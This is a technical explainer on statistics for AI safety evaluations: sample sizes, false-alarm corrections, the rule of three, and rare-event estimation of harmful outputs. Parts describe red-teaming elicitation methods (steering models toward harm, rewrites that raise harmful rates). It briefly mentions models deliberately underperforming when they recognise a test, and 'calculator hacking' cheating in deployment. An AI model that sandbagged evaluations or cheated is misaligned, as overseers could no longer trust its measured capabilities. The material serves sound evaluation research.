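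The trial was still large enough to provide evidence about very big effects. Vaccaro and colleagues advise planning for the smallest effect that matters for safety, for example a fivefold increase, with 95% power. Detecting a fivefold rise from 5% to 25% takes about 80 people per group, close to the number Hong and colleagues had. Their 95% interval for the ratio of success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, which is good evidence against fivefold uplift from those models but poor evidence against a doubling. Whether the trial was big enough therefore depends on the amount of uplift assumed for the S in the biology row.

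Recording partial progress can recover some of the lost statistical power. In the laboratory trial, the group with AI models was ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. In an exploratory analysis, the probability that AI helped people get further was 81% to 96%, depending on the task. A planner can't simply measure these steps instead of completion, because an attacker can get further and still fail to make a virus.

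Asking each person more questions also produces more data, but answers from the same person aren't independent. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, ten people without a science background each did many written tasks, while 47 people with a science background typically did a single longer task. If a tester split 47 people into two nearly equal groups and scored each person pass or fail, the trial could reliably detect an improvement on a 20% success rate only if the model raised it to about 60%.

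### Why spread and price are a poor guide to the split

Statisticians have a standard answer to how to divide a sample between groups, which *TS-Neyman* (2026) traces to a 1934 paper by Jerzy Neyman. Suppose the tester wants one weighted average of the success rates in several categories. Category i has weight Wᵢ, spread σᵢ (the standard deviation of a single trial's result), price cᵢ and nᵢ trials. The tester minimises the variance of the average within the budget B:

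$$\min \sum_i \frac{W_i^2\sigma_i^2}{n_i} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i c_i n_i = B$$

At the best division, an extra dollar reduces the variance by the same amount in every category. One more trial in category i reduces it by about Wᵢ²σᵢ²/nᵢ², so a dollar reduces it by Wᵢ²σᵢ²/(cᵢnᵢ²). Setting this equal across categories gives

$$n_i \propto \frac{W_i\sigma_i}{\sqrt{c_i}}$$

With equal weights, a category with twice the spread gets twice as many trials. A category whose trials each cost four times as much gets half as many, so it takes twice the money.

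This makes sense when a tester wants an average, such as the success rate across several kinds of cyber task that inform one decision. Even then, the gain can be small. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026), a version of the rule reduced the squared error on a general-knowledge test to about 84% of the error from random sampling, while equal shares reduced it to 91%.

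The rule can divide the budget poorly when each category needs its own decision. Suppose a developer has $100,000 for two categories. In cyber, the model's true success rate is 50%, the pass mark is 20% and a trial costs $100. In biology, the true rate is 10%, the mark is 15% and a trial costs $200. The spread is 0.5 in cyber and 0.3 in biology.

| Division | Cyber trials | Biology trials | Power in biology |
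|---|---|---|---|
| Neyman, equal weights | 541 | 229 | 58% |
| Enough for 80% power in each | 17 | 363 | 80% |
| 17 in cyber, the rest in biology | 17 | 491 | 91% |

Neyman's rule allocates over half the budget to cyber, where about 17 trials would have been enough because the model is far above the mark. Biology gets too few trials to show that the model is below its mark, even though $74,300 would have paid for adequate tests of both. The rule produces a precise estimate of the average success rate, about 30%, which doesn't help with either decision. It doesn't account for how close each category is to its mark, the prior, or the losses.

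A tester also has to estimate the spreads before using the rule. A different paper called *Position* (2025), about theories of AI capability, suggests running a few trials in every category and using the observed spreads to divide the remaining trials. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites research showing that noise in a small pilot can make this method worse than dividing the trials equally. The problem is worse for dangerous capabilities because if the first few trials in a category all fail, the estimated spread is zero and the category gets no more trials, even though the model may succeed one time in twenty.

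### False alarms across 30 categories

Suppose a developer tests 30 categories and each test has a 5% false-alarm rate. If the model is safe in all of them and the tests are independent, there is a 79% chance of at least one false alarm. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) describes as dividing the 5% by the number of tests. Each test is then allowed a false-alarm rate of 0.17%.

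Correcting for multiple comparisons makes real danger harder to detect. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a study of language models as survey respondents, correcting for 666 comparisons raised the smallest detectable effect from 0.28 to 0.48 standard deviations with the same 100 observations. Restoring the original sensitivity would take about three times as many observations.

How strict the correction should be depends on the cost of each error. Take 30 categories with the losses from the first worked example, S = $100 million and K = $4 million. A missed danger then costs $96 million more than adding the safeguards would have, and a false alarm wastes $4 million. Suppose the model is past the threshold in three of the categories, and each test has 80% power at a one-sided 5% false-alarm rate. The last column gives the expected loss beyond what a developer with perfect knowledge would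 pay.

| Rule | False-alarm rate | Power | False alarms expected | Dangers missed | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 0.17% | 33% | 0.05 | 2.0 | $194 million |
| No correction | 5% | 80% | 1.4 | 0.6 | $63 million |
| Cutoff set by losses | 20% | 95% | 5.3 | 0.15 | $36 million |
| Safeguards everywhere, no tests | – | – | 27 | 0 | $108 million |

With the Bonferroni correction, the developer would do better to skip the tests and add safeguards everywhere. Even the conventional 5% significance level is too strict here.

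The cutoff in the third row comes from τ, the likelihood ratio above which the developer should add safeguards. With a prior of 10%, τ is 0.375. It doesn't depend on the number of categories, so testing more of them is no reason to require stronger evidence of danger in each, unless the added categories have a lower prior probability of danger, π. If safeguards cost $50 million instead of $4 million, τ rises to 9 and the best false-alarm rate falls to about 1.7%. A strict standard is therefore reasonable when false alarms cause large losses, for example by keeping a useful medical model from researchers.

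Vaccaro and colleagues also argue from the same asymmetry for lenient corrections, and they want reports to include both corrected and uncorrected results. Hong and colleagues made no correction across the separate laboratory tasks, because each measured a distinct skill and they thought an adjustment would be too conservative. Success in cell culture was 68.8% with AI and 55.3% without, and the chance of a gap at least that large if AI made no difference was 5.9%. That falls just short of the usual standard for a scientific claim that AI helps with cell culture, but it is still a warning worth acting on for a developer deciding whether to keep safeguards on, if the safeguards have few drawbacks.

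The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is a less strict correction than Bonferroni. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged categories, which helps if each flag leads to an expensive follow-up. Arawjo recommends corrections that account for correlation between tests, because Bonferroni is needlessly strict when results are correlated. These methods recover some statistical power, but they still start from a tolerated rate of false alarms and don't account for how harmful a miss would be.

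A lenient cutoff makes it more important to fix the analysis in advance. A developer that chooses among several scores, pass marks or subsets after seeing the results can usually find one that looks safe, and correcting for 30 categories doesn't account for that choice. The developer should record the main score and cutoff for each category before testing, along with π, S and K, and report every test it ran.

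## Work out what a test with no dangerous results proves

A test with no dangerous results gives an estimated success rate of zero, but a model that succeeds one time in fifty will usually fail ten times in a row. The usual error bars are useless when the estimate is zero, but the tester can instead work out which success rates would make such a result unlikely.

Suppose each trial gives a dangerous result with probability p, independently of the others. A single trial is clean with probability 1 − p, so n trials are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

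$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, and ln 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean trials, the bound is about 1%. The approximation is slightly too high for short tests. After ten clean trials it gives 30%, but the exact bound is 26%.

### The rule of three

Statisticians call the 3/n approximation the rule of three. Thomas Louis wrote about the problem in 1981, and James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained the rule to doctors in a 1983 article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) repeats the 1983 article's main example. An old X-ray contrast agent caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one had caused none in 167. The upper bound on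 the new agent's rate is 1.8%, 12 times the old agent's rate, so the result didn't show that the new agent was safer. Showing that would have taken about 2,000 patients without a reaction.

Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations. None of the series reported a major blood-vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The true rate could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 for a larger series or 12 in 100 for a smaller one.

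The rule of three approximates the Clopper–Pearson bound, which also works when some trials give dangerous results. For k dangerous results in n trials, the upper limit is the rate at which k or fewer would occur 5% of the time. When k is zero, this is the exact formula above. A two-sided 95% interval allows only 2.5% for error at the upper end, which raises the limit for a clean test to about 3.7/n, so testers should state which version they used. The lower limit after a clean test is always zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as the typical outcome of ordinary sampling, because models trained to avoid harm rarely produce a harmful output.

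### How many clean trials exclude a given rate

Kaur solves the formula for n. At 95% confidence, it takes 299 clean trials to exclude a rate of 1%, 2,995 to exclude 0.1% and 29,956 to exclude 0.01%. At $10 per attempt, AISI's average for its narrow cyber tasks, these tests would cost roughly $3,000, $30,000 and $300,000. At $20,000 per attempt, the price in the first worked example, even the 1% test would cost about $6 million.

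Not every test needs to exclude such low rates. In that example, a model past the threshold succeeds in 20% of attempts, and 14 clean trials are enough to exclude that rate. Lower rates matter more when attackers can keep trying. At a rate of 1%, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. To be 95% confident that this attacker's chance of at least one success is below 10%, a tester needs about 2,840 clean trials, or about 28 for every attempt the attacker can make.

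### How far a clean result should shift belief

Kaur also considers how strongly a clean result favours one possible rate over another. The comparison is between a model that gives harmful outputs at rate p and one that does so half as often, because a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports most commonly claim. The likelihood ratio after n clean trials is

$$\left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^n$$

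A large shift in belief takes more trials than establishing the bound, because a clean result may also be unlikely at the lower rate. If the higher rate, p, is 1% and the lower rate is 0.5%, 299 clean trials in a row would happen 5% of the time at the higher rate and 22% of the time at the lower one. That result excludes 1% at 95% confidence but multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by only about 4.5.

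| Higher rate, p | Trials to exclude p at 95% | Trials to shift the odds 2-fold | 10-fold | 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |

The last three columns depend heavily on the lower rate. If the safer model never gives a dangerous result, as the earlier examples assumed, a tenfold shift in the odds at 1% takes 230 trials instead of 458. If its rate is 0.9%, the same shift takes about 2,280. A planner therefore has to specify both an acceptable rate and a dangerous one. τ then determines how far the odds have to move.

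When the decision depends on a rate, a single harmful output can be reassuring. In 520 prompts, a model with a 1% rate would produce about five harmful outputs on average, and a model with a 0.5% rate two or three, so seeing only one favours the lower rate. This reasoning doesn't apply to a capability threshold, because one reproducible success shows that the model has the ability.

### What eight public test suites could establish

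Kaur applied these formulas to eight public test suites with 250 to 2,100 prompts each. Kaur assumed the same harm rates for every suite, so the results show what a suite of a given size could establish if those rates were right, not how any current model behaves.

Seven of the eight suites have the 299 prompts needed for an assumed rate of 1%, but none has the 2,995 needed for 0.1%. At the lower rate, AdvBench, a widely cited set of 520 adversarial prompts, would produce no dangerous results 59% of the time, and the largest suite would produce none 12% of the time. Comparing two models to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power takes about 3,700 prompts per model. The eight suites have between 15% and 59% power for that comparison.

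The count of seven includes suites that don't measure harmful help. SafetyBench, the largest, is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. XSTest, the smallest, has 250 safe prompts that check whether a model refuses too often. A perfect score on either would be poor evidence that a model won't help an attacker.

Developers can still publish the bound from a small suite. If none of 520 prompts produces a harmful answer, the bound is 0.57%, so a million similar requests could still produce about 5,700 harmful answers. In nine documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials.

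The two numbers also have to describe the same kind of trial. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported four problem prompts out of 328, but the test collected five responses to each prompt. Readers can calculate the rate per prompt but not the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience, because the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses among all 1,640.

### Making 30 bounds hold at once

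Running 299 trials in each of 30 categories doesn't justify a developer's claim, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1% in every category. If every true rate were exactly 1%, there would be a 79% chance that at least one of the 30 independent tests came out clean by luck and gave a false bound, the same figure as for false alarms.

The developer can limit the chance of any false bound to 5% by dividing the 5% equally among the categories, as in the Bonferroni correction. For m categories, each then needs

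$$n = \frac{\ln(0.05/m)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

With m = 30 and p = 1%, each category needs 637 trials instead of 299, for a total of 19,110 instead of 8,970. The number per category grows slowly with m, and 300 categories would need 866 trials each.

These extra trials are worth buying only if someone needs the joint claim, since the τ for each category's own decision stays the same.

Bounding the average rate across categories takes far fewer trials than bounding the rate in each one. If ten trials in each of the 30 categories produce no dangerous results, those 300 trials together bound the average rate at 1%. But the bound for any single category is still 26%, so the model could often succeed in one category even if the average is low.

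### The square-root rule

A planner who has a budget B and wants low bounds where harm would be worst can weight each bound by its severity. Category i has severity Sᵢ, price cᵢ and nᵢ trials, and after a clean test its bound is about 3/nᵢ. The planner then solves

$$\min \sum_i S_i\,\frac{3}{n_i} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i c_i n_i = B$$

As with Neyman's rule, an extra dollar has to lower the sum by the same amount in every category. Here that amount is about 3Sᵢ/(cᵢnᵢ²), which gives

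$$n_i \propto \sqrt{\frac{S_i}{c_i}}$$

If every trial costs the same, a category 100 times as severe as another gets 10 times as many trials. Suppose two categories have severities of 100 and 1, and the budget covers 1,100 trials.

| Division | Severe category: trials, bound | Mild category: trials, bound | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 550, 0.55% | 550, 0.55% | 0.55 |
| In proportion to severity | 1,089, 0.28% | 11, 27% | 0.55 |
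| Square root of severity | 1,000, 0.3% | 100, 3% | 0.33 |

When trials cost the same in every category, dividing them in proportion to severity does no better than dividing them equally, whatever the severities. This is because each extra trial in the severe category lowers its bound by less than the one before, while the mild category's bound rises sharply as it loses trials.

The square-root rule doesn't account for priors, so a category in which the model almost certainly lacks the ability gets as many trials as an equally severe one in which the chances are even. It also doesn't account for decisions, so it can use a whole budget without affecting any. Suppose a planner has 22 trials for two categories, each with π = 10%, q = 20% and K = $4 million, and S is $10 billion in the first and $100 million in the second. The rule gives 20 trials to the first category and two to the second.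 Release without safeguards has the lower expected loss only after 26 clean trials in the first category and five in the second, so the developer adds safeguards in both whatever the tests find. Running all 22 trials in the second category would cut its expected loss from $4 million to about $0.5 million.

The sum that the rule minimises isn't an expected loss either, because an upper bound can be far above a reasonable estimate. Winkler and colleagues reworked the contrast-agent example with a prior centred on the old agent's rate. They estimated that after 167 patients without a reaction, the next patient had a 0.022% chance of reacting, about one-eightieth of the rule of three's bound.

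Treating the bound as an estimate can understate a danger. One of the three statisticians had a newborn daughter who was the first to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her chance of having the disorder was 1.8% if the rule-of-three bound was used as the false-positive rate, but 5.3% if the rate was based on everything the three knew about the test.

Winkler and colleagues recommend using all the available information instead of a deliberately pessimistic bound. This is good advice when solid evidence supports the prior, such as long experience with an older drug. Developers rarely have such evidence for a new model, which may be much more capable than the last one. The choice of prior matters most when there are few trials. After ten clean trials, priors that statisticians regard as neutral can put the 95% limit anywhere from almost zero to 24%.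 A planner who distrusts every available prior could reasonably use the square-root rule for a first draft, after removing the categories in which no result obtainable within the budget could change the decision.

### Similar prompts and repeated prompts

All these bounds assume independent trials, but testers often write many prompts from one template. In the worst case, a model responds the same way to every prompt from a template. A suite of 300 prompts from 12 templates then amounts to 12 trials, and the bound rises from 1% to 22%.

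Real suites are less extreme. The design effect gives a rough correction, but for clean results Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, which allows the rate of dangerous results to vary between templates. Suppose the correlation between prompts from the same template is 0.1 and the true rate is 1%. All 300 prompts would come out clean about 23% of the time, compared with 5% if they were independent. The tester would need about 25 templates, or 625 prompts, to lower that chance to 5%.

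Sending the same prompt many times shows whether it occasionally causes a failure. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) gave four models about 90 prompts from a public safety benchmark, first three times each and then 100 times each, with the models' randomness set to its minimum. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), a shorter account that puts the number of prompts at about 225, reports that 82% of prompt-model pairs had no failures in three samples. With 100 samples, every model had fewer prompts that never failed.

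The models were small or are now old, so the percentages may not apply to frontier models. But the pattern fits the formula. A prompt that works 5% of the time will fail three times in a row 86% of the time. Three clean samples exclude only rates above 63%, while 100 exclude rates above 3%.

Three samples per prompt give the right average failure rate across many prompts, apart from random error, so the shorter account's conclusion that testing with few samples underestimates how often models fail is misleading. Testing with few samples does underestimate how many prompts can sometimes produce a failure, which matters if attackers share the prompts that work. A tester who wants to bound the average rate should therefore test new prompts before repeating old ones, and reserve large numbers of repeats for prompts that attackers are likely to reuse.

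Broadwater found that the estimated rates settled after 20 to 50 samples per prompt, and suggests stopping then. That could be too early for a dangerous capability, because 50 clean samples still leave an upper bound of nearly 6%. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) recommends at least three samples per prompt, because the majority verdict from three matched the majority from 20 in 95% of cases. Matching the majority is a weak standard for severe harm, since a prompt that gets dangerous help nine times in 20 could still have a safe majority.

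The count also depends on how a dangerous result is defined. In Broadwater's tests, GPT-OSS-20B failed 7.8% of the time when incoherent answers counted as failures and 1.3% of the time when only harmful answers did. The developer should record this definition, along with the main score and cutoff, before testing.

### From test prompts to real use

Even with thousands of independent prompts, the bound applies only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur proves this with a hypothetical model that gives harmful answers only to one kind of request, which almost never appears in the test but makes up nearly all real use. The test will almost certainly produce no harmful answers, although the rate of harmful answers in real use is close to 100%. The developer therefore needs a separate argument that links the test to real use.

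The gap may be large in practice. Kaur compared the text of two public suites, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. Prompts within the suites scored about 0.18 for similarity to each other but only about 0.06 for similarity to the real queries. However, those queries came mostly from ordinary users, so the suites could still resemble the requests of real attackers.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested one possible link at OpenAI. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the new model's release, they ran the same checks on its real conversations.

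When the real frequency of a kind of misbehaviour had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For some kinds of forbidden content, OpenAI could also make predictions from prompts it had selected because they had caused trouble before. For those kinds, predictions from the replays were right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for predictions from the selected prompts. The predicted frequencies were usually within a factor of two to five of the real ones. For GPT-5.4, though, the replays were no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model.

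The replays' largest error for GPT-5.4 was on a form of cheating called calculator hacking. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the real one, rather than to changes in what users asked, so simulating the model's tools better might reduce these errors.

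One way to adjust a bound for these errors is to multiply it by the size of the error. Before GPT-5.4's results were in, the team set about 0.003% as the lowest frequency at which they expected to detect a new kind of misbehaviour. By the rule of three, a bound that low requires about 100,000 clean conversations. If the rate in testing can differ from the rate in real use by a factor of 21, those conversations support a bound of only about 0.06% on the real rate.

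Replays are much less useful for putting an upper bound on misuse. The sample left out business customers, developers who connect to the models through their own software, and conversations with file attachments, any of which could include attackers. Attackers are probably rare among the remaining users, and they may change their methods once a new model is out. A comparable test for misuse would need a large collection of real attack requests, and Kaur knows of none that is publicly available.

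## Handle events too rare to count

Ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 at 95% confidence takes about 300,000 trials in which the event never occurs, or $3 million at AISI's average of $10 per attempt. Whether such a low rate matters depends on what each attempt costs the user. An attacker who pays $10 each time would spend about $1 million per success, which is too expensive to help most criminals. But chatting costs users almost nothing. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a kind of harmful reply that occurs once in 100,000 messages would appear over 25,000 times a day.

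Kaur calculates the rate below which a clean benchmark can't provide the required evidence. Suppose testers can write at most N independent prompts, and a safer model gives harmful answers r times as often as a dangerous one, with r below 1. The lowest rate at which a clean result can reach τ is about

$$p_{\min} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\tau)}{N(1-r)}$$

With 100,000 prompts and r = 0.5, a clean result can't halve the odds of danger if the dangerous model's rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Reducing the odds 100-fold requires a rate of at least 9 in 100,000. Kaur doesn't claim that any category falls below this threshold, since nobody has measured the rates well. For a category that does, Kaur recommends looking for other kinds of evidence instead of building a larger benchmark. Testers can also count near misses as dangerous results, which raises the rate, but this helps only if near misses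 are more common in dangerous models than in safe ones.

### How much evidence one trial provides

Kaur measures evidence in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds. Let q₁ be the chance that a trial gives a dangerous result if the model has the capability, and q₀ the chance if it doesn't. The earlier examples assumed that q₀ was zero. One clean trial provides

$$\kappa = \left|\log_2 \frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right| \text{ bits}$$

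In Kaur's illustration, an expert campaign succeeds 90% of the time against a capable model and 10% of the time against an incapable one. A failed campaign therefore divides the odds that the model is capable by nine, which is 3.17 bits of evidence. If a prompt draws a harmful answer 0.1% of the time from a dangerous model and 0.05% of the time from a safer one, a harmless answer provides only about 0.0007 bits. Matching one failed campaign takes roughly 4,400 harmless answers. If both rates were 100 times lower, it would take about 440,000.

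Kaur chose these rates for illustration. If the safer model never gave a harmful answer, about 2,200 prompts would be enough. The comparison also requires the campaign and the prompts to test the same thing. A campaign that tests whether an expert can get dangerous help from a model is weak evidence about how often the model harms ordinary users.

A campaign that usually succeeds against dangerous models can still be a poor test. If it succeeds 90% of the time against capable models and 85% of the time against incapable ones, five clean campaigns provide 2.92 bits of evidence, less than one clean campaign in the first example. A success raises the odds of capability by only 6%. Campaigns could succeed this often against incapable models if graders count textbook knowledge as dangerous help. A developer that reports only how often its red team succeeded hasn't shown that the team can tell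 dangerous models from safe ones.

Testers can estimate q₁ by running the whole procedure on a positive control. Kaur finds that developers routinely build these controls but almost never publish how often the test detects them. To estimate q₀, testers need a model that lacks the capability, perhaps an older one. If they can only put an upper limit on q₀, using that limit gives a cautious value for κ.

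A few control runs leave q₁ very uncertain. If a campaign succeeds in nine of ten runs on the control, the 95% lower bound on q₁ is 61%. With q₀ at 10%, a clean campaign might provide only 1.2 bits instead of 3.17. Control runs use as much of the budget as real ones, but testers can reuse the results for later models if they keep the procedure the same.

Mythos Preview could serve as a control for the simulated network attack, which it completed in six of ten attempts. But it would probably overstate q for a borderline model, because a model far past the threshold is easier to detect than one just past it. The estimate of q would also be too high if the new model recognised the test and deliberately underperformed.

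### Forecasting from the most dangerous prompts

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a small test to predict how dangerous the worst prompt will be in a much larger deployment. It measures each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a single reply shows the harmful behaviour. Two prompts may both fail to produce that behaviour in ten attempts even though one has 1,000 times the elicitation probability of the other.

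Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Results from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggest that for large n

$$-\ln(-\ln Q(n)) \approx a + b \ln n$$

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend it. On this line, the size of the probability's exponent shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose one prompt in 100 has a probability above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, so the method predicts about 2.7 for one prompt in 10,000 and 1.8 for one in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 prompts would then work about 1.7% of the time, compared with about 0.01% for the worst prompt in a test of 1,000.

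In the main experiment, a Claude model with weakened refusals wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of the prompts to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence because they could calculate it without sampling answers. The results may therefore differ for harmful answers in general.

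The extrapolated forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50). If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the transformed probabilities, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extrapolation.

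Forecasts can also help divide a red-teaming budget. Jones and colleagues tried to predict whether a cheap model writing many attack prompts would find a more dangerous one than an expensive model writing fewer. They were right in 63% of 223 cases, compared with 54% for always picking the option that won more often. When the two results differed by more than a factor of 100, they were right 79% of the time.

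These forecasts assume that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same source, which may not hold because attackers adapt to a new model. The experiments also extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, far less than a service that handles billions of messages would need. Because a third of the forecasts were too low, a reassuring forecast is weak grounds for removing safeguards, though a worrying one can justify adding them.

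### Making rare outputs more common

Measuring elicitation probabilities by ordinary sampling is expensive. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the cost by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model. They find the average difference between the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless examples, then add it while the model writes. They correct for the change with importance sampling:

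$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here P(xᵢ) is the original model's probability of writing answer xᵢ, Q(xᵢ) is the unsafe version's probability, and h(xᵢ) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose every harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely from the unsafe version as from the original. If 50 of 500 answers are harmful, each of those 50 counts as a thousandth of an answer, so the estimate for the original model is 0.05/500, or one in 10,000.

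Angell and colleagues tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely reply to each request, 1.6% of the replies were harmful. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests. Importance sampling matched the rates from those large samples with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate rates near one in 10,000 from 500 answers. The comparison is rough at the lowest rates, because a rate of one in 10,000 produces only one harmful answer on average in 10,000 ordinary samples.

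These estimates apply to one exact wording. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each request 25 times without trying to attack the model being tested. Llama-3.1-8B had about a one in 8 million chance of giving a harmful answer to one request, but a 28% chance for the most dangerous rewrite of it. This is another reason to test new prompts before repeating old ones. The method also requires a reliable judge of harm and the model's weights, which most outside testers don't have.

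Liu and colleagues got worse results when they tested this method with 1,024 samples on Llama-3.1-8B. Its average estimate was off by 31% for disinformation, 44% for hate and 129% for illegal goods. But they may have tuned their unsafe version of the model poorly, since it gave harmful answers less often than the original did in two of the three categories.

Their own method samples only from the original model. It pauses many partly written answers, copies the ones that seem to be heading towards harm, drops some of the others, and adjusts each answer's weight so that the estimate stays correct on average. Its errors on the same three categories were 14% to 26%. In a separate test on a roughly one-in-80,000 event, its best version was only about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling, and a version guided only by the harm score was less efficient.

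In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) retrained the model to make the rare event common, then applied the same kind of correction. They tested this on simple events whose true probabilities they could calculate. The table gives results for GPT-2 Small, an old model with about 120 million parameters, where the event was three given words appearing in order. Each method had to come within a factor of ten of the true probability in 95% of repeated estimates.

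| Chance of the event | Ordinary samples needed | Samples needed after retraining | Total computing cost relative to ordinary sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 390 | 1,156 | 96 | 59 times |
| 1 in 9,700 | 28,999 | 256 | 2.4 times |
| 1 in 33,000 | 99,215 | 256 | 0.69 times |
| 1 in 174,000 | 521,040 | 512 | 0.13 times |
| 1 in 800,000 | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 0.03 times |

Retraining reduced total computation only when the event was rarer than about one in 30,000. For single words with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in 100 million, it cut computation more than 800-fold. Nobody has checked whether savings this large occur with a frontier model or a realistic danger, partly because the true rate is hard to establish.

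Importance sampling can also produce an estimate of danger that looks stable but is far too low. This can happen if the altered model rarely produces one kind of harmful answer, because the sample may then contain no examples of it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the sampled answers can't rule out other routes to the event.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* describes an algorithm that computes a lower bound on the probability that a model answers a prompt harmfully. It explores possible answers word by word, favouring branches that look harmful, and adds up the exact probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. The total can't exceed the true probability, even if the search misses most harmful answers. For a prompt about making an explosive, the algorithm used only 1,000 tokens to prove that a small Llama model's rate was at least 4 in 10 million. Ordinary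 sampling with the same budget found nothing harmful and gave an upper bound of about 5%. The true rate could be anywhere between those figures, so the method can prove that a danger exists but can't show that it is rare. In this test, an answer counted as harmful if it contained one of three chemical names, and the guarantee covers only that definition.

Testers without access to the weights have fewer options. One method, from *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026), needs only prompts and replies. The researchers find the prompts that produce the most extreme replies, make variations of them, and repeat the process with a higher threshold each time. If a tenth of the prompts pass at each of five thresholds, the final event has a probability of one in 100,000. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often GPT-5.4 and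 Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce excessively long answers. However, their prompts come from an artificial distribution, and they warn against reading the results as rates in real use. The method also needs a score that rises as replies get closer to the dangerous behavior, and many dangerous capabilities have no such score.

### What testing can't establish about very low rates

Engineers of aircraft software faced this problem decades ago. The usual target for airliners is at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher would take about 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years, of testing without a failure. In 1993, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no statistical method could avoid the need for such long testing, including models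 that extrapolate from how failures become rarer as engineers fix bugs. Littlewood likewise writes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only "relatively modest" levels of reliability can be justified scientifically.

Suppose a tester assumes at first that every failure rate is equally likely, then runs 100,000 trials without a failure. The chance that the next 100,000 trials will also be free of failures is about 50%, and the chance for the next billion is about one in 10,000. A well-founded prior could justify much more confidence, but most of that confidence would then come from the prior.

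Multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards gives their combined failure rate only if the failures are independent. If a filter misses one attack in 1,000 and the model's own refusals fail against one in 1,000, both would then fail together once in a million attacks. But attackers look for prompts that defeat both. Butler and Finelli rejected the assumption of independence for backup programs written by separate teams, because nobody can confirm it by experiment at such low rates. Confirming the one-in-a-million figure directly would take about 3 million attacks.

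Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also from 1993, is more hopeful about combining different kinds of evidence. It suggests that this could raise the level of reliability engineers can justify, though not enough to solve the problem. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

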